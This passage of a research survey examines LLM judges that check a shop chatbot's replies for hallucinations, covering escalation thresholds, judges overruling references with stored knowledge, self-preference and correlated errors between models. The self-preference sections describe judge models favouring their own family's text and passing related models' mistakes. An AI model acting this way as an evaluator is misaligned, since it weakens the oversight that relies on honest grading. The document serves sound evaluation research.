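Li and colleagues used JEV as the first judge and GPT-6 as the second. In their main tests, the judges chose the better of two responses to the same request. These tests did not involve hallucinations.

| Pairs | JEV alone | Passed on | With escalation | GPT-6 alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,340 from RewardBench (chat, safety, reasoning) | 92.8% | 25% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
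| 270 from JudgeBench (difficult questions with one correct response) | 81.3% | 65% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| 570 from two new workloads | 76.1% | 74% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

For RewardBench and JudgeBench, the threshold of 0.9 was chosen on 96 other pairs. Across the 1,610 pairs, escalation was 93.4% accurate, 0.9 points above GPT-6 alone, at 41% of its fee. Escalation can beat the stronger judge because JEV was sometimes confident and right where GPT-6 was wrong. But most of these pairs come from RewardBench, where JEV alone was as good as GPT-6.

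The new workloads are a harder test because Li and colleagues fixed the procedure before calling any model and chose tasks on which they expected JEV to be weak. Escalation matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it saved only a quarter of the fee because JEV was unsure about most pairs. The typical delay hardly changed, at 1.87 seconds compared with 1.91.

A cheap first judge also needs confidence scores that help the software decide which verdicts to accept. When GPT-4.1 mini replaced JEV as the first judge, accuracy stayed within a point of GPT-6's, but the cost rose to 62% of GPT-6's on RewardBench and 98% on JudgeBench. Based on GPT-4.1 mini's confidence, the software could accept fewer than half of the model's verdicts on RewardBench and only 8% on JudgeBench.

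Li and colleagues also calculated how escalation would have performed on HaluEval's short answers. A threshold of 0.9 would have sent 17% of them to GPT-6 and kept 99.8% of GPT-6's accuracy at 20% of its fee. On the 240 answers with corrected labels, a threshold of 0.8 would have sent 11% to GPT-6 and matched its accuracy of 98.3% at 13% of its fee. These figures are the closest to the shop's task, but they are somewhat optimistic because the same answers were used to compare the thresholds and to score them.

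No threshold would have helped on HaluEval's general responses, where the judges were no more confident when they were right.

### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on the task. Staying within half a point of GPT-6 required escalating no cases on RewardBench, 11% of the short answers on HaluEval and 90% of the pairs on JudgeBench. The shop therefore has to choose its threshold using its own replies.

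Li and colleagues recommend labelling about 100 items and running both judges on all 100. For each possible threshold, the user calculates how much accuracy would change compared with using the stronger judge alone. The simplest rule is to take the lowest threshold that loses no more than two percentage points on those items. In simulations, the chosen threshold actually lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of cases, because a small sample can make a risky threshold look safe.

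A stricter rule allows for the uncertainty:

average change − 1.645 × standard deviation / √(number of items) ≥ −0.02.

The change for each item is 1 if escalation corrects an error by the stronger judge, −1 if it introduces one, and 0 otherwise. On one set of 100 labelled pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, which would satisfy the simple rule. But the left side of the formula was −0.043, so Li and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.95, which lost nothing. With 96 labels, the stricter rule reduced the risk of losing more than two points to about 5%.

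Labeling 100 replies at 100 seconds each would take the shop less than three hours, whereas training a detector might require thousands of labels. However, the rule counts all errors equally. If only 10% of the bot's replies contain a hallucination, a random sample of 100 would include about ten, too few to show whether escalation misses more false promises. The shop should add known hallucinations to the sample and check the miss rate separately.

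### When both judges make the same mistake

Escalation cannot correct an error that both judges make. Rao and Callison-Burch examined how often this happens with JEV, the Decider and three inexpensive generative judges. The judges rated essays, chatbot replies, dialogues and other texts against written criteria, so this test did not focus on hallucinations either.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared 84 of JEV's most confident errors with the generative judges' verdicts on the same items. In 96% of cases, the generative judge gave the same wrong answer as JEV. If the judges had made their errors independently, the match rate would have been about 50%. For the Decider, the match rate was 86.5%, against an expected 48%.

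Escalation therefore added little accuracy. Starting with JEV gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen on the test items. Using more expensive models as the second judge gained at most 1.7 points over the best single judge of either price level. But in seven of the nine sets of texts, escalation matched the best generative judge for less than half its cost.

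Some of these shared errors may be matters of opinion. Most of the criteria used a rating scale, and the human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident errors that had several ratings. An unsupported claim about a returns period leaves less room for disagreement.

A second judge may also be able to correct more errors in hallucination checks against a source than in checks of logic or instructions. Liu and colleagues found that the Decider and gpt-6-sol were both wrong on only 4% of items about conflicts with context, but on 11% to 13% of items about logic and instructions. Much of this difference probably arises because the Decider tends to miss errors while gpt-6-sol tends to raise false alarms. Passing items from the Decider to gpt-6-sol would help only if the Decider had low confidence in its answers on the hallucinations it missed, and Liu and colleagues did not test that combination.

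Li and colleagues and Rao and Callison-Burch both found that escalation can preserve a good judge's accuracy for less money, but neither found a large gain over the best judge. Subramanian reached a similar result with Claude Opus 5.5 as the second judge. On a test of instruction-following, escalation matched Opus's accuracy while passing 17% of the items to it. On JudgeBench, escalation remained two to three points behind Opus even when it passed on 41% to 60% of the items.

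### Giving the decision model an answer to compare

Subramanian also tried using the stronger model before the decision model. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference answer to each question, and the decision model then checked only whether a response's final answer agreed with it. On JudgeBench, this raised JEV's accuracy from 82.3% to 91.4%. Eleven of the 14 decision models in the study scored between 90% and 93%, close to the 94.7% that Opus 5.5 reached with reasoning.

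One reference can be used to judge many responses, so this method is cheap when the same question comes up repeatedly. In a test with 16 responses to each question, writing one reference and calling JEV 16 times cost half a cent, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost about eight cents.

For its most common questions about returns, the shop could write reference answers from the policy once and have a decision model compare every matching reply with them. An error in a reference would affect every verdict that relied on it, so staff should check the references before the shop uses them.

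## When the judge trusts its own knowledge over the evidence

A policy or reference answer can improve a verdict only if the judge relies on it. A faithfulness check tests whether the evidence supports the claim, but the judge's knowledge from training often suggests an answer to a different question, whether the claim is true. When the two answers differ, the judge can make two kinds of error.

Suppose the shop's bot also answers shoe-care questions from a short guide the shop wrote. The guide wrongly says that suede shoes can go in the washing machine, and it does not mention heat.

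| The bot's reply | Does the guide support it? | Is it true? | Right verdict | Verdict from stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep suede away from radiators. | No | Yes | Flag | Pass |
| You can machine-wash suede. | Yes | No | Pass | Flag |

The first error is a miss and the second is a false alarm. The shop would probably want to know that its guide is wrong, but a flag on the reply suggests that the bot misread the guide. Checking the guide separately would be a better way to find such mistakes.

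Ordinary accuracy scores can hide both errors. If a benchmark's sources are true, they mostly agree with the judge's stored knowledge, so the judge can give the right verdict without using them. Researchers therefore remove or change the sources and check whether the verdict changes.

### How much outside knowledge to allow

Whether the judge should flag the advice about radiators depends on the standard, and published standards differ. Under the faithfulness prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), the judge should mark common knowledge as supported. Under a prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), it should instead count facts that are "only true based on external knowledge" as hallucinated. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) labels a statement that the source neither implies nor contradicts as "fabricated" only if world knowledge does not support it either.

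If the prompt has no rule about outside knowledge, the judge may use it in some cases and not in others. A shop that wants its bot to stay within the guide should state that rule in the judge's prompt.

### Verdicts that survive without evidence

In the deletion test by Deng and colleagues, models without further training sometimes still reached the right verdict after the evidence they had cited was deleted. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept on FEVER after the first and fourth rounds of deletions.

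| Model | After the first deletion | After the fourth deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% |

The second column better reflects how much the models use stored knowledge, because after the first deletion an article may still contain other sentences that settle the claim, as articles often do. On scientific claims, GPT-4o mini kept only 1% after the fourth deletion. It may know less about those claims, or the research abstracts may have had little text left to cite. All four models are small or old by current standards.

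### Legal claims

*When Citations Mislead?* studies the same problem in law, where a statement can be legally correct and still have no basis in the case a lawyer cites for it. Its benchmark, PARCEL, contains 3,396 short claims that a language model wrote about decisions of the New York Court of Appeals. The relevant decision supports a quarter of the claims, contradicts half and neither supports nor contradicts the rest. Seven models received each claim with the full decision and had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not found".

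The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, and only Llama 3.3 70B scored below 90%. But on average the models accepted 15.4% of unsupported claims, compared with 4.3% of those the decision contradicted. Llama accepted 49% of the unsupported claims. Gemini 3 Flash accepted between 3% and 4% of each kind, though it had helped build the benchmark, which may have given it an advantage.

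On average, the models did worst on claims that mentioned a plausible precedent the decision never cites, labelling 72% of them correctly. Without Llama, which scored 24%, the average is about 83%, close to the 84% for claims that the court had declined to address an argument nobody raised. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95% on the false precedents, but only 86% on claims that swapped the majority's view with a dissenting judge's.

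The researchers read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong and repeatedly found that the models had relied on legal knowledge over the text. One claim described a case as an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gives only the number of the statute, § 600 (2) (a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law. The models matched the statute to the offence and accepted the description, which is legally accurate but does not appear in the decision.

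A lawyer might call that a fair paraphrase, so the label depends on whether knowing the statute counts as part of reading the decision. The 27 claims are also less than 1% of the benchmark. They show that the error occurs, but not how many of the accepted unsupported claims it explains.

### Swapping the reference answer

A stricter test replaces the evidence with something the judge should know to be false. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 13 judges with four sets of questions. Each question had a true reference answer, a wrong one, and a full-sentence reply to match each. The judge saw the question, one reference and one reply, and decided whether the reply was correct. Of the four possible pairings, the judge should accept the reply only in the two where it matches the reference.

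The wrong references came mainly from two kinds of swap. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same question set. For example, Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake that a person might make, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made of.

On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps of the reference cut GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 98.5% to 49.8%.

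| Judge | Rejected the true reply, which contradicts the reference | Accepted the false reply, which matches the reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.1% | 47.1% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 24.0% | 92.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o scored near chance, but it was rejecting nearly every reply rather than guessing. It correctly rejected the true replies, which contradicted the reference, but also wrongly rejected the false ones because they contradicted its stored knowledge. The small Qwen3 model mostly made the opposite error, accepting true replies that contradicted the reference. Qwen2.5 72B often made both errors and scored well below chance.

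All 13 judges lost accuracy under random swaps on every set of questions, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. Plausible swaps reduced accuracy less: on SciQ, GPT-4o lost 22 points rather than the 49 it lost under random swaps, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 13 rather than 60. Lee and colleagues suggest that random swaps conflict more strongly with what the judge knows. A judge might also treat an absurd reference as a typing error. Real references are rarely that absurd, so the plausible swaps are probably a better guide to everyday use.

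### Is stored knowledge the cause?

A judge might fail this test because it cannot follow the instructions, rather than because it trusts its own knowledge. To check, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions directly, kept those where its answer differed from the true reference, and used that answer as the wrong reference. On the one set for which they show this result, the accuracy gap between the true and swapped references nearly disappeared. The judges could therefore grade against a wrong reference when they agreed with it.

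The control is less decisive than it seems. On these questions the true reference contradicts the judge's own answer, so a judge that always put its own answer first should have done worse with the true reference. The judge did not do worse, but it may have had low confidence in its own answers, since they were wrong. Some conflicts were also slight. For example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the reference was "separationism".

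Two other results support the explanation that judges rely on stored knowledge. Judges lost more accuracy when the wrong reference named a famous person (such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man) than an obscure one. They also lost more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

### Larger models and reasoning models

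Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models do not solve the problem. Their figures support this for models that answer immediately, but less so for models trained to reason before answering. The table shows how many points four versions of Qwen3 lost under random swaps.

| Model | SciQ | NQ-Open (general questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 44.3 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 40.0 | 14.6 |
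| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 7.2 |

The larger model lost slightly more than the smaller one when both were plain versions, but far less when both were reasoning versions. GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, so its small losses fit the same pattern, although it differs from GPT-4o in many other ways.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about strong models, warning that the bias may grow in the most advanced ones, but the result it cites shows GPT-5.2 following the passage too much. The warning is based on GPT-5.2 having the steepest fall in accuracy when a passage contradicted what it knew. That fall was steepest when the model had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. Its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its knowledge and 33.7% with a plausible one that contradicted it. The model was also answering multiple-choice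 questions in this experiment, not judging replies.

Another of their results is more relevant to judges. When told to answer only from a passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate if the passage was implausible and contradicted its knowledge than if the passage agreed with it. Some of the passages were absurd, such as one claiming that a dance party had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, but the result still shows that a strong model did not always keep to the text when told to.

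*Task Matters* also includes a small test of GPT-4o as a judge. On 50 answers, Cohen's kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human annotators, and 0.90 between the annotators themselves. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

In one disagreement, the question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The reply also said yes but repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Many users would want a warning about that reply, but GPT-4o's task was only to compare it with the reference.

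### Too much trust in the evidence

Judges from 2026 can also rely too heavily on part of the evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested judges on answers that cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges were given the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new standards. In some runs, they were also given a line from an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standard as still in force. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each judge detected.

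| Judge | Texts only | Texts and faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

This could happen after the shop replaces its returns policy. If the judge sees both policies and an index that still lists the old one as current, it may approve replies based on the old policy.

Shah and colleagues did not test stored knowledge directly, because the clues that the record was wrong were in the texts. But their results suggest that a judge does not always favor its own conclusions over information in the prompt. The form of the evidence also matters, since a short, authoritative statement can outweigh longer texts that suggest otherwise.

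### What instructions can change

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore its own knowledge. Lee and colleagues tried this and three other prompt changes with GPT-4o. The table shows how many points GPT-4o lost on SciQ when the reference was wrong.

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Use only the reference, even if it differs from what you know | 34.1 | 20.2 |
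| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Written reasoning, majority of several attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The explicit instruction helped on all four question sets, but removed only about a third of the loss from random swaps and much less of the loss from plausible ones. The worked examples did not help on SciQ, even though they showed the judge how to accept a reply that matched a wrong reference.

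Written reasoning reduced the damage from plausible swaps but increased the damage from random ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 random-swap cases that GPT-4o got wrong only when it wrote out its reasoning. In all 50, it had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. In the *Jungle Book* example, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan. Reasoning can help the judge detect the conflict, but the judge may then resolve it in favour of its own knowledge. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 did better than the plain ones, so asking for reasoning in the prompt does not replace using a model trained to reason.

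Stronger wording does not reliably fix this either. In *Task Matters*, changing "based only on" to "MUST strictly and exclusively use" raised the average score of Mistral 7B from 46.5 to 49.5 but lowered that of OLMo2 7B from 44.5 to 30.8. Both are small, older models. Repeating the passage several times helped models answer from it, but the paper did not test this with judges, and the repetition would raise the input cost of every check.

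Instructions had a larger effect on excessive trust in the record. When Shah and colleagues warned the judges that the record might be incomplete, or labelled it as an unverified note, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude regained most of the catches they had lost. Gemma regained at most 5 of its 13. These instructions also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help.

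### Events after the judge's training

A judge's training data ends at some date. If a bot correctly names the winner of last month's election, a judge without evidence may have no stored information to support the claim, or may label it false because its training data names the previous winner. Without evidence, judges already score near chance on some general responses, and recent events make the task harder.

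*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on real claims, many from fact-checking websites, without giving them evidence. GPT-4o's macro-F1 was 58% on claims about general knowledge and 49% on claims about news events. The claims from fact-checking websites date from 2020 to 2025, so GPT-4o may have learned about some of the events in training. The news claims may also have been harder in other ways.

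The judges could answer "unknown", which is often the best answer about an event they have never heard of. GPT-4o gave that answer for 4% of claims about general knowledge and 32% of claims about news events. Even with this option, its verdicts on news events had almost no correlation with the truth.

Evidence can solve the problem only if the judge accepts it. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,995 true claims about events that happened after all seven tested models were trained. They kept only claims that the models had judged false without evidence, then supplied the correct evidence and asked again.

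| Model | True claims still judged false |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% |
| Phi-4 | 75.5% |

In a faithfulness check, these rejections would be false alarms on replies that a source supports. The evidence may not have covered every detail of every claim, but this cannot explain such large differences between the models. However, every claim in the test is true, so a judge that accepts any claim presented with evidence would get a perfect score.

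Llama's low error rate may partly reflect this. In a second test, the researchers gave the models altered evidence that contradicted the facts. Llama kept 31% of its originally correct verdicts, while DeepSeek kept 70%. The researchers count this in DeepSeek's favour because they score verdicts by whether they are true. A faithfulness check would reverse the ranking, since a judge should follow the source even when the source is wrong. The researchers also found that larger Llama 3 models struck a better balance between correcting their own errors and resisting false evidence, but they again scored verdicts by truth rather than faithfulness to the source.

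A team can estimate when a judge's knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) has 1,713 questions about dated news events from the previous five years, chosen because nobody could have answered them accurately before the news broke. A sharp drop in accuracy marks the approximate end of the model's training knowledge. The judge needs evidence to assess claims about later events, and the team should check that it accepts true ones when given that evidence.

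## Preference for related models and shared errors

A judge may also do worse when it checks the output of a closely related model. Suppose the shop's policy says that returned shoes must reach the warehouse within 30 days, but the bot tells a customer to post them within 30 days. If the bot and the judge run on models from the same company, the judge might pass this reply because it favours text from related models or because it misreads the policy in the same way.

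A judge may pass a related model's mistake for two reasons. One is self-preference, the tendency to rate text from its own model or model family higher than the text's quality warrants. A judge with this bias might flag the same mistake in a reply from another company's model. The other is a shared error. If the judge takes "reach the warehouse" to mean "post", just as the bot did, it would pass the mistake even if a member of staff had written it. This can happen without favouritism, because the judge doesn't detect the mistake.

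Using a judge from another company addresses the preference for related models, but it helps with shared errors only if that judge interprets the policy differently from the model it evaluates.

### How much judges favour their own text

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the size of self-preference in faithfulness checks. Each of the public leaderboard's 1,719 prompts contains a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens. A response passes only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because all three were also competing on the leaderboard, their scores were averaged. On average, the judges rated their own outputs 3.23% higher than those of other models.

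The paper reports no adjustment of this figure for quality, so quality may explain some of the difference. The published scores allow a rough adjustment. This table shows the share of responses that each judge passed, averaged over the public and private halves of the prompts.

| Responses from | Gemini as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0% | 74.6% | 83.6% |
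| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 73.3% | 85.0% |

The judges passed 82.9% of their own responses and 80.9% of the other two models' responses. Every judge and every model has equal weight in both averages, so differences in strictness and quality largely cancel out. Some of the two-point gap could be chance, since each score on one half of the prompts has a margin of error of two to three points.

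Both figures are small compared with the judges' ordinary errors. On a separate set of 402 responses with human labels, the three judges passed between 32% and 56% of the inaccurate ones. Their strictness also varied far more than their favouritism. Gemini's pass rate was about 15 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's.

Averaging the scores of three judges dilutes self-preference. If one judge adds two points to a related model's score, the average rises by less than one point. A model unrelated to any of the judges still gets no such increase. All nine models on the first leaderboard came from the three companies that supplied the judges, so none had this disadvantage.

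### Comparing the judge with an independent score

A better test compares responses that an independent judge considers equally good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 responses from nine models. Three trained annotators rated each response on six qualities, including faithfulness, and the nine models then rated the same responses. The analysis used a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to a judge's rating:

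judge's rating = judge's leniency + sensitivity × human score + own-text bonus + family bonus + adjustment for the quality rated + error

The own-text bonus applies only when the judge wrote the response, and the family bonus only when a related model did. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and an own-text bonus of 0.25, and the other terms are zero. If humans score two responses at 0.5 each, the judge gives another model's response 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

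The real bonuses were much smaller, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favouring their own text by roughly 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. That is enough to reverse a close ranking but would change few individual verdicts. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

On faithfulness, most GPT and Claude judges favored their own text little or not at all. Mistral Large favored its own text more on faithfulness than on other qualities. Llama 3 8B marked its own text down sharply, although humans rated the models almost equally faithful. A company that used Llama to check a Llama chatbot might therefore have more trouble with false alarms than with leniency.

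The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more self-preference on correctness, meaning factual accuracy. The cause may be a repeated error rather than favouritism. A model that has learned a false statement can write it in an answer and later judge it true. If the human annotators mark the answer wrong, the regression counts the difference as an own-text bonus, although the judge might have accepted the same statement from any writer.

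The human scores are also an imperfect measure of quality. On faithfulness, all three annotators agreed on 83% of responses, but agreement beyond chance was only 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the scores miss real differences in quality, some of the bonus may be deserved. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the human scores with ratings from unrelated models, and adjusting for length made almost no difference. But the judgments date from November 2024, so they are weak evidence of the size of the bonus in current models.

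### Self-preference or a hard question?

Many tests of self-preference use questions that the judge answered wrongly. The judge compares its own wrong answer with another model's right one, and choosing its own counts as self-preference. But a judge that could not answer the question may also fail to recognise the right answer, and may then choose a wrong one whichever model wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the difference:

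self-preference = probability of a vote for the judge's own wrong answer − probability of a vote for another model's wrong answer

Applying this control to four earlier studies, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, left only 10.4% of the originally measured self-preference. About half of the results lost statistical significance. The table shows how much the outcome varied.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Difference from votes for another model's worse answer |
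|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice exam questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Multiple-choice exam questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Truthfulness | 28.9% | +12.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Truthfulness | 37.6% | +9.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

In the control, GPT-4 voted for other models' weaker summaries even more often than for its own, so its apparent preference for its own summaries disappeared. That result comes from only 59 summaries, and GPT-5 determined which summaries were weaker. On truthfulness, the task in the table closest to a factuality check, all three judges still showed a self-preference of 9 to 12 points after the control. The truthfulness labels were decided by majority vote among three other language models, so they may contain those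 models' errors.

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether a judge's own wrong answer might be more persuasive than the replacement. They repeated the test using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar but more uncertain. This supports their explanation that much of the apparent favouritism was a judge failing to recognise an error it had also made.

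The self-preference that remained tended to be larger in larger models, so a stronger judge is not necessarily less biased. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a different method and also found that more capable models were often no less biased. They tested 20 models on pairs of responses that two separate judges had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of ten. Having the judge compare the responses on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. But the two scoring judges gave the same response scores that differed by 0.54 points on average, so many of these pairs may not have been equal in quality.

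Asking the judge to reason first is a less reliable remedy. Roytburg and colleagues found that, with the control in place, written reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, notably in Qwen models.

### Familiar text

A judge can prefer responses from its own model family even when it didn't write any of them. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had judges from four model families choose the better of two responses to 194 open-ended requests. No judge rated its own responses, and every judge saw each pair in both orders. The table shows how often each family's responses won, counting a tie or a verdict that changed with the order as half a win.

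| Responses from | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

All four families did better with their own judge, by 6.7 points on average. The Qwen and Yi judges had the same bias, 7.6 points, once the comparison allows for every judge rating Qwen's responses highly and most rating Yi's poorly. Without that adjustment, the Qwen judge would look heavily biased and the Yi judge fair, because the Qwen judge rated Qwen's responses 16 points higher than other families', while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi's.

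Awuni and colleagues then tested whether the probabilities that judges assigned to the text could explain this preference. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to the judge, with a typical token probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for text from other families. When the regression included this difference, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

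The judges may therefore favour text because it is familiar more than because a related model wrote it. If so, hiding which model wrote a reply would not remove the preference, and a model from another company with a similar style might benefit too. However, the experiment did not vary the text's predictability while holding its quality constant. Similar training could make a text more predictable to a judge and separately make the judge rate it higher, so the 61% does not show how much of the preference familiarity causes.

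These were also choices between two chatbot replies, where taste matters, whereas most hallucination judges check one reply against a source. In Liu and colleagues' test of such checks, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol had about the same balanced accuracy on responses from older GPT models as on those from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. This shows no obvious family effect, although the judge could still have been somewhat more lenient toward the GPT responses.

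### Measuring errors in common

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Researchers isolate shared errors by looking only at the questions that both models got wrong. The share of these questions on which the two gave the same wrong answer is a simple measure of error correlation.

Suppose a judge and a second model each answer the same 100 four-option multiple-choice questions. The judge gets 80 right and the other model gets 70. The judge then grades the other model, using its own answers as the answer key.

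| | Questions | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | Right |
| Judge right, model wrong | 15 | Wrong |
| Judge wrong, model right | 5 | Wrong |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | Right |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | Wrong |

The two models made the same mistake on 9 (60%) of the 15 questions that both got wrong. The judge gives the model 65 + 9 = 74 marks, four more than the correct total of 70. If the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed on about 5 of the 15, and the judge would have given the correct total.

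The 60% is realistic. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of 71 models on one leaderboard. When both models in a pair answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, where chance would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance.

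Models also marked one another, as in the example. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge with a wrong answer in its key marks the right answer as a mistake. Each judge used the same key for every model it marked, though the result can look exactly like self-preference.

Two models from the same developer tended to share more errors, but a shared developer was not always the strongest predictor. On the first leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement on errors by 2.2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5. On the second, a shared developer added 6.6 points, a shared base architecture added 7.6, and accuracy mattered less. As models improve, their remaining errors may therefore become more alike.

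A company's name may also be a poor guide to how similar two models are. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

### Two families, the same wrong verdict

Those questions mainly tested stored knowledge. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges also share errors when they have evidence. Several judges received the same evidence, including some irrelevant passages, for 300 real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The judges could answer "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence".

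Qwen 3.5 27B was right on 156 claims and Gemma 4 31B on 157. Both models were wrong on the same 124 claims, about twice as many as the 66 or so expected if their errors were unrelated. They gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124, although different companies developed them.

Qwen 3.5 9B and 27B made less similar errors than the two larger models from different families. Both Qwen models were wrong on 88 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 65 of them. The study also measured error consistency, which is 0 when two judges' errors coincide only as often as their accuracy predicts and 1 when they err on exactly the same claims. It was 0.52 for the two Qwen models and 0.78 for the two larger models.

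The 115 shared verdicts probably overstate how often both judges misread the evidence. The larger models often answered "not enough information" where the reference label was "supported". One claim named two men who went to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the prison sentences but did not name the men. Both larger judges answered "not enough information", while Qwen 9B accepted the claim, matching the reference label. In a strict faithfulness check, the larger judges would arguably be right.

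The prompt may have contributed to this caution, because it required evidence for the whole claim and the team had developed it with the 9B model. The models also ran in a compressed form with reasoning switched off. Even so, if the shop considers such evidence sufficient, a second judge with the same cautious standard will repeat the first one's false alarms, even if it comes from another company.

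Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure in which two models proposed quotations for or against the claim, an auditor model decided what each quotation showed, and ordinary software worked out the verdict. If the auditor accepted enough evidence, this verdict replaced the judge's. They compared auditors from different families, with Qwen 27B as both the judge and the model proposing quotations. On the claims that the judge got wrong, the procedure's own verdicts were wrong in 24 of 52 cases with a Qwen 27B auditor and in 32 of 59 with a Gemma auditor. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that an auditor from another family is more independent.

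The smaller Qwen model helped more as an auditor, raising the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 186, apparently because it reached decisions more readily. This gain hardly supports the elaborate procedure, though, since Qwen 9B also got 186 right when it judged the claims on its own.

### Less correlation, much the same blind spot

Two judges that can answer only "hallucinated" or "sound" always agree when both are wrong, because each item has only one wrong verdict. For such judges, what matters is how often they are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two models both accept the same false claim. Its rate is

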